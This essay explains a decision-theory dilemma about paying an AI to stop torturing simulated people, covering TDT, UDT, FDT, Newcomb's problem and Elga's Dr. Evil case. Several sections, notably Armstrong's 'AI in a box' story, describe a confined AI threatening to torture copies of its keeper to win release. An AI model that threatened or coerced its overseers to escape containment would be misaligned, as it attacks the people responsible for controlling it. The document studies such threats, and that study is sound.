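# Should a timeless or updateless agent pay an AI to stop torturing simulated people?

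## What is the dilemma, and where did it come from?

An AI creates a billion simulated people and starts torturing them. It then offers to stop permanently in exchange for something. The agent who receives this offer cares what happens to the simulated people and has to decide whether to accept.

The dilemma is whether a timeless or updateless agent should pay an AI to stop torturing simulated people. It is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose well given what one wants and believes. It comes from a comment thread on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. In February 2010, a few people there concluded that the agent should refuse if the AI began the torture in order to be paid for stopping, but should pay if the AI tortures because it enjoys it. This answer looks odd because the victims suffer the same amount either way and the price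 may be the same too, so the AI's reasons seem irrelevant to someone who wants the suffering to end.

The commenters reached this answer for agents that follow timeless decision theory (TDT) or updateless decision theory (UDT). Both theories were new at the time, and their inventors, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Wei Dai, took part in the thread.

### The 2010 exchange

The thread appeared under a post by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, "The AI in a box boxes you". In Armstrong's story, an AI is confined to a computer and can talk to its keeper, Dave, only through a text terminal. When it fails to persuade Dave to release it, the AI threatens to create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It adds that Dave may be one of the copies himself. Much of the discussion was about that possibility, but a smaller conversation set it aside and dealt with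 the threat itself.

Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), wrote that he always presses the reset button in situations like this and so will never find himself in one. He reasoned that an AI able to simulate him would foresee the reset and have no reason to make the threat. Wei Dai answered that the AI could claim to have already tortured or spared the copies, based on its prediction of the keeper's decision. A reset would then come too late to prevent any torture.

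Dai then raised a more general worry, that an AI which cares about people is open to extortion by one that doesn't, because the second AI can simulate people and threaten to torture them. A paperclip maximizer, an AI that wants only more paperclips, can't be threatened this way. If Dai was right, caring about others is a disadvantage in bargaining, and possibly a severe one, because an AI with enough computing power can simulate as many victims as it likes.

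Yudkowsky replied that the correct answer seemed obvious to him, writing "I ignore all threats of blackmail, but respond to offers of positive-sum trades". Blackmail here covers any extortion, which means harming or threatening someone in order to be paid to stop. A positive-sum trade leaves both sides better off than if neither had tried to influence the other. He admitted that he wasn't sure how to derive the rule, because it relied on parts of TDT and UDT that nobody had worked out yet. The attitude was already familiar in his circle, and one commenter recalled a whiteboard note that read "The Singularity Institute does NOT negotiate with counterfactual terrorists".

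Some people doubted that the paperclip maximizer is immune. One commenter said that a threat to withhold paperclips would work on it. Someone replied that a wise paperclip maximizer would ignore threats to destroy paperclips but listen closely to offers to make new ones, just as a wise friendly AI would ignore threats of torture. If that is right, the rule applies to anything that wants something and can be bargained with, whether or not it is compassionate.

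Another commenter tried to summarize Yudkowsky's idea as a rule that you should decide as though someone who knows you completely is simulating you. An agent that refuses blackmail in every such simulation gives a superior being almost no reason to blackmail it in reality. The commenter added that this protects only against harm from beings that can negotiate, and not against something like a supernova, which will happen however the agent responds to threats.

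A further reply introduced the case of the billion tortured beings to illustrate the commenter's view that the difference between blackmail and trade "seems to revolve around the AI's motivation". In this case, two AIs do the same thing and make the same offer. If the AI started the torture as blackmail, a TDT or UDT agent should refuse. If it started because it enjoyed torturing, the offer is positive-sum and the agent should accept. The next commenter agreed, but added that the test "reaches into the arbitrary past" and would treat even an AI that decided a billion years ago to enjoy something because the enjoyment would make better blackmail material as a blackmailer. The commenter who invented the case had also asked about an AI that starts torturing by mistake, having misjudged the agent. The one-line answer was to ignore it or retaliate out of spite.

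The discussion consisted of little more than a few short comments, which gave conclusions but very little argument. Yudkowsky presented a model of blackmail at a workshop at the Singularity Institute, and Armstrong wrote it up in *The Blackmail Equation*. In it, a mysterious stranger threatens to reveal a Countess's affair. She pays, the stranger keeps quiet, and the harm never happens. The torture case is worse in this respect because the AI has already started, so the simulated people suffer some harm even if the agent pays at once.

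Yudkowsky has kept to the rule. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes a later version, in which he argues that a rational agent should do at least as well for itself as a rock, since behaving like a rock is simple and takes few resources. He says an agent gains from building in a capacity to respond to positive-sum offers, but not from building in one to respond to threats. He makes one exception, for an opponent that wants to punish a particular way of deciding and will accept a loss to do it.

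### Newcomb's problem and three ways to choose

TDT and UDT are easiest to understand through Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. In the version given in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a player faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before the player chooses, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time puts the million in box B only if she predicts that the player will leave box A behind. The player may then take box B alone or both boxes.

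Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects from now on are best. A player who follows it reasons that the contents of box B are fixed. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't, so the player takes both.

The faulty step in this reasoning is hard to find, but players who follow it end up with less money. With a 99% predictor they average $11,000, while players who take only box B average $990,000. The predictor can be much less accurate than that, as long as her action depends at least slightly on what the player will do. If she is right with probability *p*, taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 on average and taking two is worth (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so one box is better when *p* exceeds 50.05%.

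Causal theorists reply that the predictor pays people for being irrational. Yudkowsky (2010) illustrates this objection in *Timeless Decision Theory* with a superintelligence that gives money to anyone who believes the sky is green. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor cares only what the player will decide, not how, so anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box. They agree that it would be unfair to reward people for following a particular procedure, such as always picking the alphabetically first option. This seems a good answer to the charge of unfairness, but many philosophers still take both boxes.

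Even a causal theorist accepts that a player should resolve to take one box if she can make the resolution unbreakable before the predictor examines her, because the resolution would then cause the predictor to fill that box. A CDT agent would make this resolution, though she would regret it later with the boxes on the table. Binding oneself in advance to an act one might later prefer to avoid is called precommitment.

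Yudkowsky uses precommitment to separate Newcomb's problem from cases that only look like it. In his example, a gene gives people fatal throat abscesses and also makes them like chewing gum, which protects the throat. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among people without the gene, the figures are 8% and 11%. Learning that a friend has started chewing gum is bad news because it suggests that she carries the gene. But nobody has a reason to precommit to avoiding gum, since doing so would remove the protection without changing their genes. Unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, the gene does not act on a model of the person's choice.

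A TDT agent gets the benefit of the resolution without having had to make it. Yudkowsky's forum post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* summarizes the theory in one sentence, and the LessWrong Wiki's *Timeless decision theory* uses similar wording. Both say to decide as if determining the output of the abstract computation that one implements. That is, the agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts that procedure.

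Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the idea with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both display 7336 when adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but it would make no sense to imagine one giving a different sum while the other stayed the same. A player's deliberation and the predictor's accurate model of it are related in a similar way. So when a TDT player imagines her reasoning leading her to take both boxes, she also imagines that the predictor foresaw it, rather than holding the prediction fixed. When she imagines it leading her to take one box, she imagines that the predictor foresaw that instead. She would be much richer in the second case, so she takes one box.

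In UDT, Dai's theory, an agent chooses a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation it might face. It follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. This makes no difference in the ordinary Newcomb problem, where the player learns nothing useful before choosing, but it does if box B is made of glass. Suppose the predictor puts $1 million in box B only for players who would leave the other $1,000 behind even after seeing the million. Once a player sees the million, leaving the $1,000 seems pointless. The UDT player leaves it anyway, because players who would take it find box B empty, so leaving it was the best policy from the start.

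It is less clear whether TDT in its original form leads to the same choice, because a TDT agent takes account of what it has seen before it decides. The torture case resembles the glass box because the agent already knows that the torture has begun when the offer arrives. The commenters of 2010 wrote "TDT/UDT" as if the two were one theory, which is harmless as long as the TDT agent doesn't treat seeing the torture as a reason to drop the policy it would have wanted beforehand.

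Later work grouped these ideas as logical decision theories, a family that includes TDT, UDT and functional decision theory (FDT). Yudkowsky and Soares, who proposed FDT, list Dai's and Yudkowsky's earlier proposals among its forerunners. They state that FDT agents resist extortion in blackmail dilemmas and don't need binding precommitments, because they can adopt the best disposition on the spot. In 2015, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein) still described two of the main ingredients as pointers to future research. These were choosing policies instead of single acts, and logical counterfactuals, which are statements about what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output from its actual one.

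### Assumptions and numbers

The dilemma assumes that the simulated people can suffer and that the agent cares about them for their own sake. It also assumes that the AI predicts what the agent will do before deciding whether to start torturing, since otherwise the agent's policy could not influence whether the torture begins. The AI keeps its word, so it stops for good if the agent pays and carries on to the end if the agent refuses. The agent can only pay or refuse, which rules out destroying the AI on the spot, as many people in the thread wanted to do.

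The argument is easier to check with a single set of numbers for utility, which measures how strongly a party prefers one outcome to another. Each party has its own scale, so 10 for the AI and 10 for the agent can't be compared. If the torture runs to its end, the agent loses 100, including 5 before it can accept the offer. If the agent makes the payment, it loses 10 and the AI gains 10. An AI that is indifferent to torture loses 1 by starting it, for example by using computing power, and nothing more by continuing. An AI that enjoys torture gains 3 by continuing.

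| Outcome | Agent | Indifferent AI | AI that enjoys torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No torture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Torture starts, agent pays | −15 | +9 | +10 |
| Torture starts, agent refuses | −100 | −1 | +3 |

The last column leaves out whatever the AI enjoyed before making the offer, since that is the same whether or not the agent pays.

Once the torture has started, the agent has lost 5 whatever it does next. It loses another 10 if it pays and another 95 if it refuses, so a CDT agent pays. It would pay either AI, because its own payoffs are the same with both. If the agent refuses, the indifferent AI ends up at −1, worse off than if it had never started, while the AI that enjoys torture still ends up 3 ahead.

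## Why refuse an AI that tortures in order to be paid?

The case for refusing depends on how the AI decides whether to start torturing. An AI that gets nothing out of torture itself will start only if it expects to be paid, and the dilemma assumes that it can predict the agent perfectly. The AI predicts how the agent would respond to the offer, then decides whether to start, and makes the offer only if it has started.

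If the agent would pay, the AI foresees this and starts the torture, because starting gets it +9 and doing nothing gets it 0. The agent then pays and ends up at −15. If the agent would refuse, the AI foresees that too. Starting would leave the AI at −1, because it would spend 1 on computing power and get nothing back, so it leaves the simulated people alone and the agent ends up at 0. The agent therefore does better by 15 if it would refuse, and the people it cares about are better off too.

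The loss of 100 from refusing after the torture has started doesn't affect this comparison, because that outcome never happens with a perfect predictor. If the AI planned to torture ten times as many people, a refuser would still end up at 0, while a payer would do worse than −15 because more people would suffer before the payment. This partly answers Dai's worry that an AI with enough computing power can simulate any number of victims, but only if the AI predicts perfectly.

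The price matters, and paying looks worse when the AI can ask for more than the 10 in the running example. Once the torture has started, a payer would rather hand over anything less than 95 than let it continue. An AI that can predict this has little reason to ask for only 10. If it asks for 94, the payer ends up at −99.

The AI predicts what the agent will do, regardless of what the agent has announced. If an agent swears never to pay but would give in on seeing the suffering, the AI will predict that it pays and will start the torture. To get the 0, the agent must be one that would refuse even while the torture was happening in front of it.

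### Why a CDT agent pays

A CDT agent can't refuse once it has seen the torture start. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, a 2023 paper that compares several decision theories in one notation, gives the CDT rule formally. For each available act, the agent needs the probability of every outcome if it intervenes to perform that act, given everything it has observed. Here it has observed torture, and its intervention changes only what comes afterwards, so the torture has started whether it pays or refuses. Paying would add 10 to its losses and refusing would add 95, so it pays.

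Knowing that the AI foresaw the payment doesn't change the agent's decision, for the same reason that a CDT player takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

As in Newcomb's problem, the same agent would have wanted to bind itself in advance. Before the AI made its prediction, the agent would have given up anything worth less than 15 for a device that forced it to refuse, but once the torture had begun, it would turn the device down. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky treats this need for precommitments as a second-best solution that uses up resources, and as a sign that the agent would not choose its own way of deciding.

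### The TDT calculation

Yudkowsky (2010) applies TDT by drawing causal diagrams that include the agent's own computation. For the torture case, such a diagram has one node for the computation's answer to "pay or refuse?". Arrows run from this node to the agent's act and to the AI's prediction, and another runs from the prediction to the start of the torture. If the answer is set to "pay", the AI predicts payment and starts the torture, and the agent pays, for a total of −15. If it is set to "refuse", the AI predicts refusal and never starts the torture, for a total of 0, so the computation returns "refuse".

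When a CDT agent considers an act, it changes only the node for that act in its causal graph and holds the AI's prediction fixed. If the AI's model of the agent is accurate, the agent knows that its act and the prediction can't differ. Yudkowsky thinks the agent shouldn't base its choice on a world where they do, since it knows that world is impossible.

### The UDT calculation

Dai set out UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He describes an agent as a program, S, that receives a string containing all its memories and sense data and returns another string, its decision. The agent cares about how certain other programs run, including the physical world, which Dai treats as a program containing S. For each possible decision, S works out how those programs would run, and it returns the decision with the best expected result.

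Dai illustrates the method with short pieces of Python. The torture case fits the same format:

```
def world():
    agent = 0
    if predict(S, "offer") == "pay":   # the AI starts
        agent -= 5
        if S("offer") == "pay":
            agent -= 10
        else:
            agent -= 95
    return agent
```

Because the AI predicts perfectly, `predict(S, "offer")` always equals `S("offer")`. If S returns "pay", the program ends at −15. If S returns "refuse", the program skips the whole block and ends at 0. The line that subtracts 95 never runs in either case, so S returns "refuse" because 0 is better than −15.

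This version of UDT picks the best output for one input at a time, rather than a whole policy at once. That makes no difference here because only one input, the offer, matters.

The equality between the prediction and the decision follows from the assumption of a perfect predictor. In general, the agent would have to examine the prediction program and judge how closely its result tracks the agent's own. Dai assigns this judgment to a "mathematical intuition" component and says that how to build one is an open problem.

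### What happens once the agent has seen the torture

An ordinary reasoner who receives the offer concludes that the torture has started and stops considering the possibility that it hasn't. In Dai's algorithm, S uses the input to identify which decision it is making, here how to respond to an offer, but doesn't then set the probability of every torture-free run to zero. S may ignore a program only if the program never calls S with this input and also runs the same way whatever S decides. The torture-free run fails the second condition, because it happens only if S would refuse. Its value of 0 therefore stays in the comparison, and the UDT agent refuses even when it can see the torture happening.

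TDT's recommendation is less clear because a TDT agent updates on what it sees. The formula in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* weights each outcome by its probability if the agent's computation gave a certain answer, given "the rest of universe". Whether the agent refuses depends on whether the torture counts as part of "the rest of universe". If the agent treats the torture as a settled fact, it compares −15 with −100 and pays, as a CDT agent would. If it treats the torture as a result of its own answer, through the AI's prediction, it compares −15 with 0 and refuses.

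Yudkowsky's theory seems better read as recommending refusal. In the standard method for causal graphs, one uses an observation to learn about background conditions, changes the node of interest, and then recalculates everything downstream of it. The start of the torture is downstream of the agent's answer, so it should change when the answer does. Holding it fixed would also mean imagining a perfect predictor who expected payment from an agent that refuses, which is the mistake Yudkowsky finds in CDT. But an agent that reasons this way has to imagine a world without the torture it is observing. It must give up either its belief that the torture is happening or its belief that the AI predicts accurately, and the formula alone does not determine which.

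Yudkowsky never claimed to have finished the theory. His 2010 paper puts off the formal algorithm because he wanted to add steps related to ratifiability. This is the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's proposal that an agent should choose only an act it would still endorse after learning it had chosen it. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* leaves other problems open, including how to draw the graphs when one computation reasons about another without running it. It also suggests that Dai and Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, may have used UDT to solve one of them.

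Even on the favorable reading, a TDT agent's refusal is less stable than a UDT agent's. Suppose the AI occasionally mistakes a refuser for a payer. A TDT agent that is sure it would refuse will conclude from the torture that the AI has made this mistake. If it then takes the mistake as given, its answer no longer affects whether the torture starts, and it is back to comparing −15 with −100. A UDT agent still gives the mistake its original low probability. The two theories that the 2010 commenters wrote as "TDT/UDT" can therefore give different answers in this case.

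### Mechanical Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares dealt with the problem of observation in their 2017 paper, using a case from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her victim. She writes a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the victim within 24 hours can stop it. The blackmailer predicts perfectly and doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she runs the program only if she foresees payment. When the program runs, it sends the victim a letter.

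This closely resembles the torture case. The harm is already on its way when the victim learns of it, and only payment can stop it. The blackmailer, like the indifferent AI, would lose by carrying out the threat. But here prompt payment prevents the harm completely.

Carl, who follows CDT, compares $1,000 with $1,000,000 and pays. Eve also pays. She follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the act she would most like to learn she had performed. The blackmailer can foresee that both will pay and can therefore blackmail them safely, though both would have paid beforehand for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

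Fiona, who follows FDT, compares what would happen if her decision procedure output "pay" or "refuse" in response to the letter. If it outputs "pay", she almost certainly receives the letter and loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", a letter would cost her $1,000,000, but she has almost no chance of receiving one. So she refuses, and would do so even after receiving the letter.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Fiona uses the letter to identify which question she is answering, even though she may seem to ignore it. Without a letter, she would be deciding what to do in a different situation and would consider a different node in her diagram. The input plays the same role in Dai's algorithm. They add that if she had acted differently, she might have observed different things. FDT settles the point that TDT left open by letting the observation change along with the decision.

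Fiona refuses even if the blackmailer's predictions are slightly unreliable. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than $1,000. At 0.11% it would cost $1,100, and Fiona would pay. (The paper gives this figure as 0.011%, which must be a slip, since the average cost would then be only $110.) Fiona follows whichever policy loses less, so she has no separate principle against giving in to blackmail.

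### Counterfactual mugging

A UDT agent's willingness to accept an immediate loss is clearest in a problem that contains no threat. In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega, an honest being that can predict anyone's decisions, has tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, and Omega asks the player for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if she would pay the $100 on tails.

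The player knows that the coin landed tails and that paying will bring her nothing. But before the toss, a player who would pay could expect $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), while one who would refuse could expect nothing. Dai works through the problem as a program and finds that a UDT agent pays, provided that its decision to pay makes Omega sufficiently more likely to predict payment. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* gives the same answer for UDT but describes TDT's answer as seemingly undefined.

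Nesov later used this problem to explain blackmail, in a comment under his post *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*. In both cases, he suggested, the agent gives something up in the situation it sees for the sake of situations it doesn't see. The mugged player pays $100 on tails to get $10,000 on heads, which makes the unseen situation better but leaves its probability at one half. The blackmailed agent instead makes the unseen situation more probable. In the torture case, refusing leaves the agent at −100 instead of −15 if the torture has started, but lowers the probability that it starts from 1 to 0. Nesov summed up blackmail as a situation that the agent wishes weren't happening and that the correct actions make as improbable as possible.

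This also helps explain why TDT does worse in the mugging than in the torture case. Whether the torture starts depends on the agent's answer, so a TDT agent can reason that a different answer would have changed it. But the coin flip doesn't depend on the answer, and once a TDT agent has accepted that the coin landed tails, it has ruled out the possibility in which it gets the $10,000.

Armstrong objected that Nesov's description was too broad because it fits blackmailers too. Someone who threatens to set off nuclear weapons that would kill both sides also commits to a terrible outcome to make it less likely. Nesov replied that blackmailers have the further option of not blackmailing anyone, so they control how good the other situations are as well as how probable they are. Armstrong asked for a worked example and didn't get one. The proposal was therefore unfinished as a definition of blackmail,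 but it accurately describes what a refuser gives up and what it gets in return.

### Is refusing irrational once people are suffering?

None of this helps the people the AI is already torturing. The agent could end their suffering by paying 10, and it counts the rest of the torture as a loss of 95. If it refuses, it knowingly lets the torture continue for the sake of a deterrent that has failed this time.

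The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a related objection in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He considers a blackmail case in which an FDT agent would let a damaging secret come out rather than pay. He traces this recommendation to Yudkowsky and Soares judging rationality by how well a pattern of behavior turns out for agents who have it, a standard he disputes. He argues that someone who has already received a blackmail demand should choose the best of her remaining options. Other people may have escaped blackmail by being stubborn, but it is too late for her to escape it that way.

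A critic of this kind can accept that refusers do better than payers, and that a CDT agent would turn itself into a refuser if it got the chance early enough. The critic denies only that refusing is therefore rational when the time comes. In a 2022 post, Schwarz describes how someone might come to think that it is. She might begin by recommending that people bind themselves to take one box in Newcomb's problem, then extend the idea to every choice in which being disposed to act a certain way is beneficial. Finally, she might say that people needn't be bound at all, since they can deliberately choose whatever an agent with the successful disposition would choose. This last step, which leads to theories such as FDT, is the one a causal theorist rejects.

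Defenders of refusal can answer that the complaint describes an impossible situation. If the AI predicts perfectly and has started torturing in order to be paid, it foresaw that the agent would pay, so the agent is one that pays. An agent that refuses could see the torture only if the AI had predicted wrongly or had started regardless of its prediction. This is correct, but it is awkward to tell an agent that sees the torture and is deciding what to do.

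Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their conclusions are odd, but they point out that CDT agents also imagine impossible things. Carl imagines refusing and finding that a perfect predictor got him wrong, while Fiona imagines refusing and never having received the letter. They also consider the objection that Fiona is deluded about causation, because she acts as if she could control an abstract function and events in her past. They reply that Carl can take only one action in a deterministic world, yet he chooses by imagining that he could take others, so if Fiona is deluded to imagine a different output, Carl is deluded to imagine a different act.

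A more practical reply is that the agent can't keep the deterrent and still pay just this once. The AI predicted what the agent would do at this very moment, when people are suffering and the AI is offering to stop for payment. A plan to refuse until the torture starts and then relent is a plan to pay, and the AI started the torture because it foresaw that the agent would relent. The critic wants the agent to pay now even though the AI predicted it would refuse, which is impossible if the prediction is accurate.

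The argument may still seem circular. The calculation favors refusal because it counts situations that the agent now knows aren't real, and whether to count them is what's in dispute. A symmetric version of counterfactual mugging weakens this charge. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then gives the player $10,000 if she would also have paid had it landed the other way. A player who cares only about the side she sees keeps her $100 and gets nothing more, while a player who pays either way makes $9,900 on both heads and tails. The paying player does better in the real situation, so we can see her advantage without counting unreal ones.

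The torture case with a perfect predictor is like this symmetric version. Payers lose 15 every time and refusers lose nothing, so no refuser's loss needs justifying. If the AI can make mistakes, the case becomes more like the original mugging, in which someone bears a real loss for the sake of a situation that didn't occur. In Mechanical Blackmail that loss would fall on Fiona, who chose the policy, and on the blackmailer, who made the threat, but in the torture case it would fall mainly on the simulated people, who had no say in the agent's policy.

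## Does it matter that the victims are simulated?

The simulated victims can be other people the agent cares about, like the billion in the original dilemma, or copies of the agent with the same memories and experiences. If the AI threatens to torture copies, the agent has a selfish reason to pay, because it may be a copy itself.

### Dave and his copies

In Armstrong's story, the boxed AI threatens to put several million copies of Dave in the situation he was in five minutes ago, replay his experiences since then, and torture those who decide not to release it. It then asks, "How certain are you, Dave, that you're really outside the box right now?"

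Each copy seems to himself to be sitting at the terminal reading the same message, so Dave can't tell from his experience whether he is the original. If the AI runs three million copies, only one in 3,000,001 people having this experience is outside the box, so Dave should apparently be almost sure he is a copy. A copy faces a thousand years of torture if he refuses and loses nothing by agreeing, since he has no real AI to release.

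One commenter objected that the AI speaks of copies it will create, so none exist yet and Dave can't be one. But a copy created later would read the same future-tense sentence and wrongly conclude that it isn't a copy.

The philosopher Adam Elga (2004) examined a similar threat in *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief*. Dr. Evil, safe in a battlestation on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force writes that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation, and that Dup is reading the same message. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well, and otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

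Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now be equally confident that he is Dup and that he is Dr. Evil. This follows from a principle of indifference about one's own location. If a world contains several people with indistinguishable experiences, each should give equal probability to being any one of them. The principle applies only to people in the same possible world, so it doesn't imply that everyone should give even odds to being a brain in a vat. That would mean living in a different world from the one we think we are in, and we can reasonably think such a world very unlikely.

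To defend the even split, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a man named Al in his sleep and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. The toss doesn't affect the duplication. When Al wakes up, he should give heads a probability of 10%, even if he learns that he is the original. Elga's controversial claim is that Al should also stay at 10% if he learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. Together these claims imply a probability of 45% each for "tails and Al" and "tails and duplicate", and 5% each for the corresponding heads cases, so Al should think he is equally likely to be the original or the duplicate.

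Elga supports the controversial claim with another case. If the coin lands heads, the researchers let only Al wake up, and if it lands tails, they let only the duplicate wake up. Elga thinks that whoever wakes up has learned nothing about the coin, because someone with those memories was going to wake up either way.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) reply in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* that this reasoning is circular, because one of its steps can be justified only by assuming indifference from the start. Suppose Al starts out 90% confident that he is the original. Then "heads and Al" and "tails and duplicate" each have a probability of 9%, so on waking he should think heads 50% likely. He stays at 10% only if he started out 50% confident that he was the original. Brian Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects to indifference principles more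 generally. He thinks they usually confuse risk with uncertainty by treating ignorance of the probabilities as if it were knowledge that they are equal.

These objections count more against the exact figure of 50% than against the case for surrender. If the torture is bad enough, even a small chance of being Dup should worry Dr. Evil. Elga assumes that Dr. Evil's plans aren't worth the risk of torture, and concludes that he ought to surrender.

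### One policy for the original and every copy

Elga's argument covers what Dr. Evil should believe and do once he has read the message, but not whether the Force would have sent it to someone who would ignore it. A commenter who discussed the paper in Armstrong's thread thought this omission was the real mistake, the same one people make when they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The commenter thought the puzzle about who one is only makes the mistake harder to see.

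Dave can't tell whether he is the original or a copy, so he can't choose to refuse only if he is the original. His perfect copies share his policy. If that policy is to agree, the original releases the AI. But if Dave would refuse, the AI stays in its box, and an AI that foresees this has nothing to gain by creating millions of copies and torturing them. A Dave who refuses therefore has little reason to think he is one of millions of copies. The high probability of being a copy depends on his being someone who would give in, so it can't by itself justify giving in.

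The AI may still need to run one copy of Dave to find out what he would do, so a Dave who refuses might be that copy. But once the copy has refused, the AI knows what Dave would do, and torturing the copy would only use up computing power.

The reply fails if the torturer ignores the agent's policy. Suppose the Force would have created Dup, and would torture him for refusing, whatever it expected Dr. Evil to do. Refusing then deters nothing. A selfish Dr. Evil who has just read the message has to account for a real chance that he is Dup. Before the message, he might have reasoned, as Elga describes, that he didn't care what happened to duplicates. An updateless Dr. Evil who judges policies by those earlier preferences still refuses, but he may surrender if he already cared about anyone who would share his memories. UDT doesn't determine which preferences he should start with.

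An agent that cares about the simulated people for their own sake avoids most of this difficulty. It counts a copy's torture as a loss whether or not the agent is that copy. In the running example, the loss of 100 already includes all the victims, so the possibility of being one of them gives the agent no further reason to pay.

### Pressing reset

Yudkowsky's answer, that he always presses the reset button, is also a policy. It can sound like a plan to switch off the AI before it hurts anyone, but that plan would fail if the torture had already happened, as Dai objected.

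Yudkowsky then edited his comment, agreeing with Dai about the timing and saying he hadn't meant to stop the torture in time. The reset protects the copies by making the threat unprofitable, though it may come too late to rescue any already suffering.

Another commenter noted that the AI could torture people later if it escaped some other way, and that other AIs with the same goals might do so on its behalf. Switching off one machine wouldn't prevent either. The deterrent still works if these AIs also torture people only when they expect to gain from it.

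### Promising to reward copies who refuse

One commenter proposed to defeat the boxed AI with more simulations. The AI can run only as many copies of Dave as fit on perhaps a cubic meter of hardware. So Dave should promise that if he ever builds a superintelligent AI, he will have it use a large part of a galaxy's resources to simulate his present situation. Every copy who refuses to release the boxed AI will get a surprise party, followed by a blissful life.

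If the boxed AI runs three million copies of Dave, his future AI runs three billion, and he is sure that the promise will come true, he has only about a 0.1% chance of being a copy who faces torture. Refusing then looks attractive even if he cares only about himself.

Before the thread, Rolf Nelson had suggested deterring unfriendly AIs by announcing that a future friendly AI would simulate them. A blog post, *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), compared a similar approach with Elga's paper, though its author guessed that Elga wouldn't really let such a threat deter him. Elga noted that Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats, each with his experiences and each facing torture if it surrendered. The Force could have responded with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga admitted he was uncomfortable with the fate of the Earth depending on a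 "brain race".

Dave's rewards also have to outweigh the torture. Even with a thousand rewarded copies for every tortured one, refusing does more expected harm than good if a thousand years of torture is more than a thousand times as bad as the blissful life is good. The commenter recognized this problem and recommended abandoning negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters, but that is a lot to ask of someone just to protect them from blackmail.

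The promise also has to be believable. The rewarded copies will exist only if Dave succeeds in building a superintelligent AI, and Elga's principle doesn't settle how to count people who may never exist. Once Dave has safely refused, he has no more use for the copies. If he is a CDT agent, he would then use the galaxy for something else, and because he can foresee this, the promise wouldn't reassure him. An updateless agent could keep the promise, but it could also simply refuse to release the AI, which would take far fewer resources.

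### Is caring about simulated people a weakness?

A commenter found a way around Yudkowsky's reset that doesn't depend on copies. The AI could threaten to torture simulated people who are very like him but who wouldn't press the button. Yudkowsky could be fairly sure he wasn't one of them, but he would presumably still care about them. This revives Dai's more general worry that an AI that cares about people is open to extortion in a way that a paperclip maximizer isn't.

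Someone suggested threatening the paperclip maximizer by melting paperclips. The reply was that making a paperclip and then melting it leaves the maximizer with as many paperclips as before, so to make it worse off, a blackmailer would have to invade its territory and destroy paperclips it already had. The maximizer, however, can create and torture people on its own computers, using only computing power and without going near anything the other side controls.

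Several people tried to find a comparable threat against a paperclip maximizer. Whether threatening to melt paperclips works depends on what the maximizer counts. If it wants as many paperclips as possible at the end of the universe, it can recycle the metal and loses only some energy. If it values each paperclip for every second it exists, it might even welcome hostage-taking, because a billion new paperclips made as hostages would count for as long as they existed. It could then feign panic and ask for more time to pay, so that they lasted longer. One commenter thought bending paperclips might work if the maximizer regarded a bent one as too spoiled to count fully but too much like a paperclip to melt down.

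The asymmetry is real, but any agent, compassionate or not, is vulnerable to extortion if others can easily create something it regards as worse than nothing. One commenter imagined an agent that hates heaps with a non-prime number of pebbles. Aliens could extort it by building huge numbers of these heaps at home and sending pictures. The paperclip maximizer has no such dislike, so it lacks this weakness, though a blackmailer could still threaten the paperclips it has or hopes to get.

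Dai compared this to a negotiation in which one side holds 100 hostages and the other holds one. The side with 100 seems to have the advantage, and he thought anyone who denied this had a large burden of proof. A commenter replied that the two sides' utilities can't be compared, and that what matters is what each side can get by refusing. It makes sense to reject a poor offer if being willing to reject it leads the other side to make a better one, however many hostages there are.

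If the AI is a perfect predictor, the number of potential hostages makes no difference to an agent that refuses to pay. But if the AI starts the torture anyway, by mistake or for some other reason, an agent that cares about simulated people loses more as their number grows.

### The aliens and General Thud

Another response is to stop caring about the simulated victims. *The Aliens have Landed!*, a LessWrong story by Tim Freeman, makes this tempting. The aliens are 2,376 small spheres, fragile enough to crush by hand. They have intercepted the brain scans of a few people and are torturing a trillion simulated copies of them. They will stop only if all ten billion humans march into death camps. When General Thud's assistant works out that surrender would do less harm in total, Thud fires him and tries to go back to sleep.

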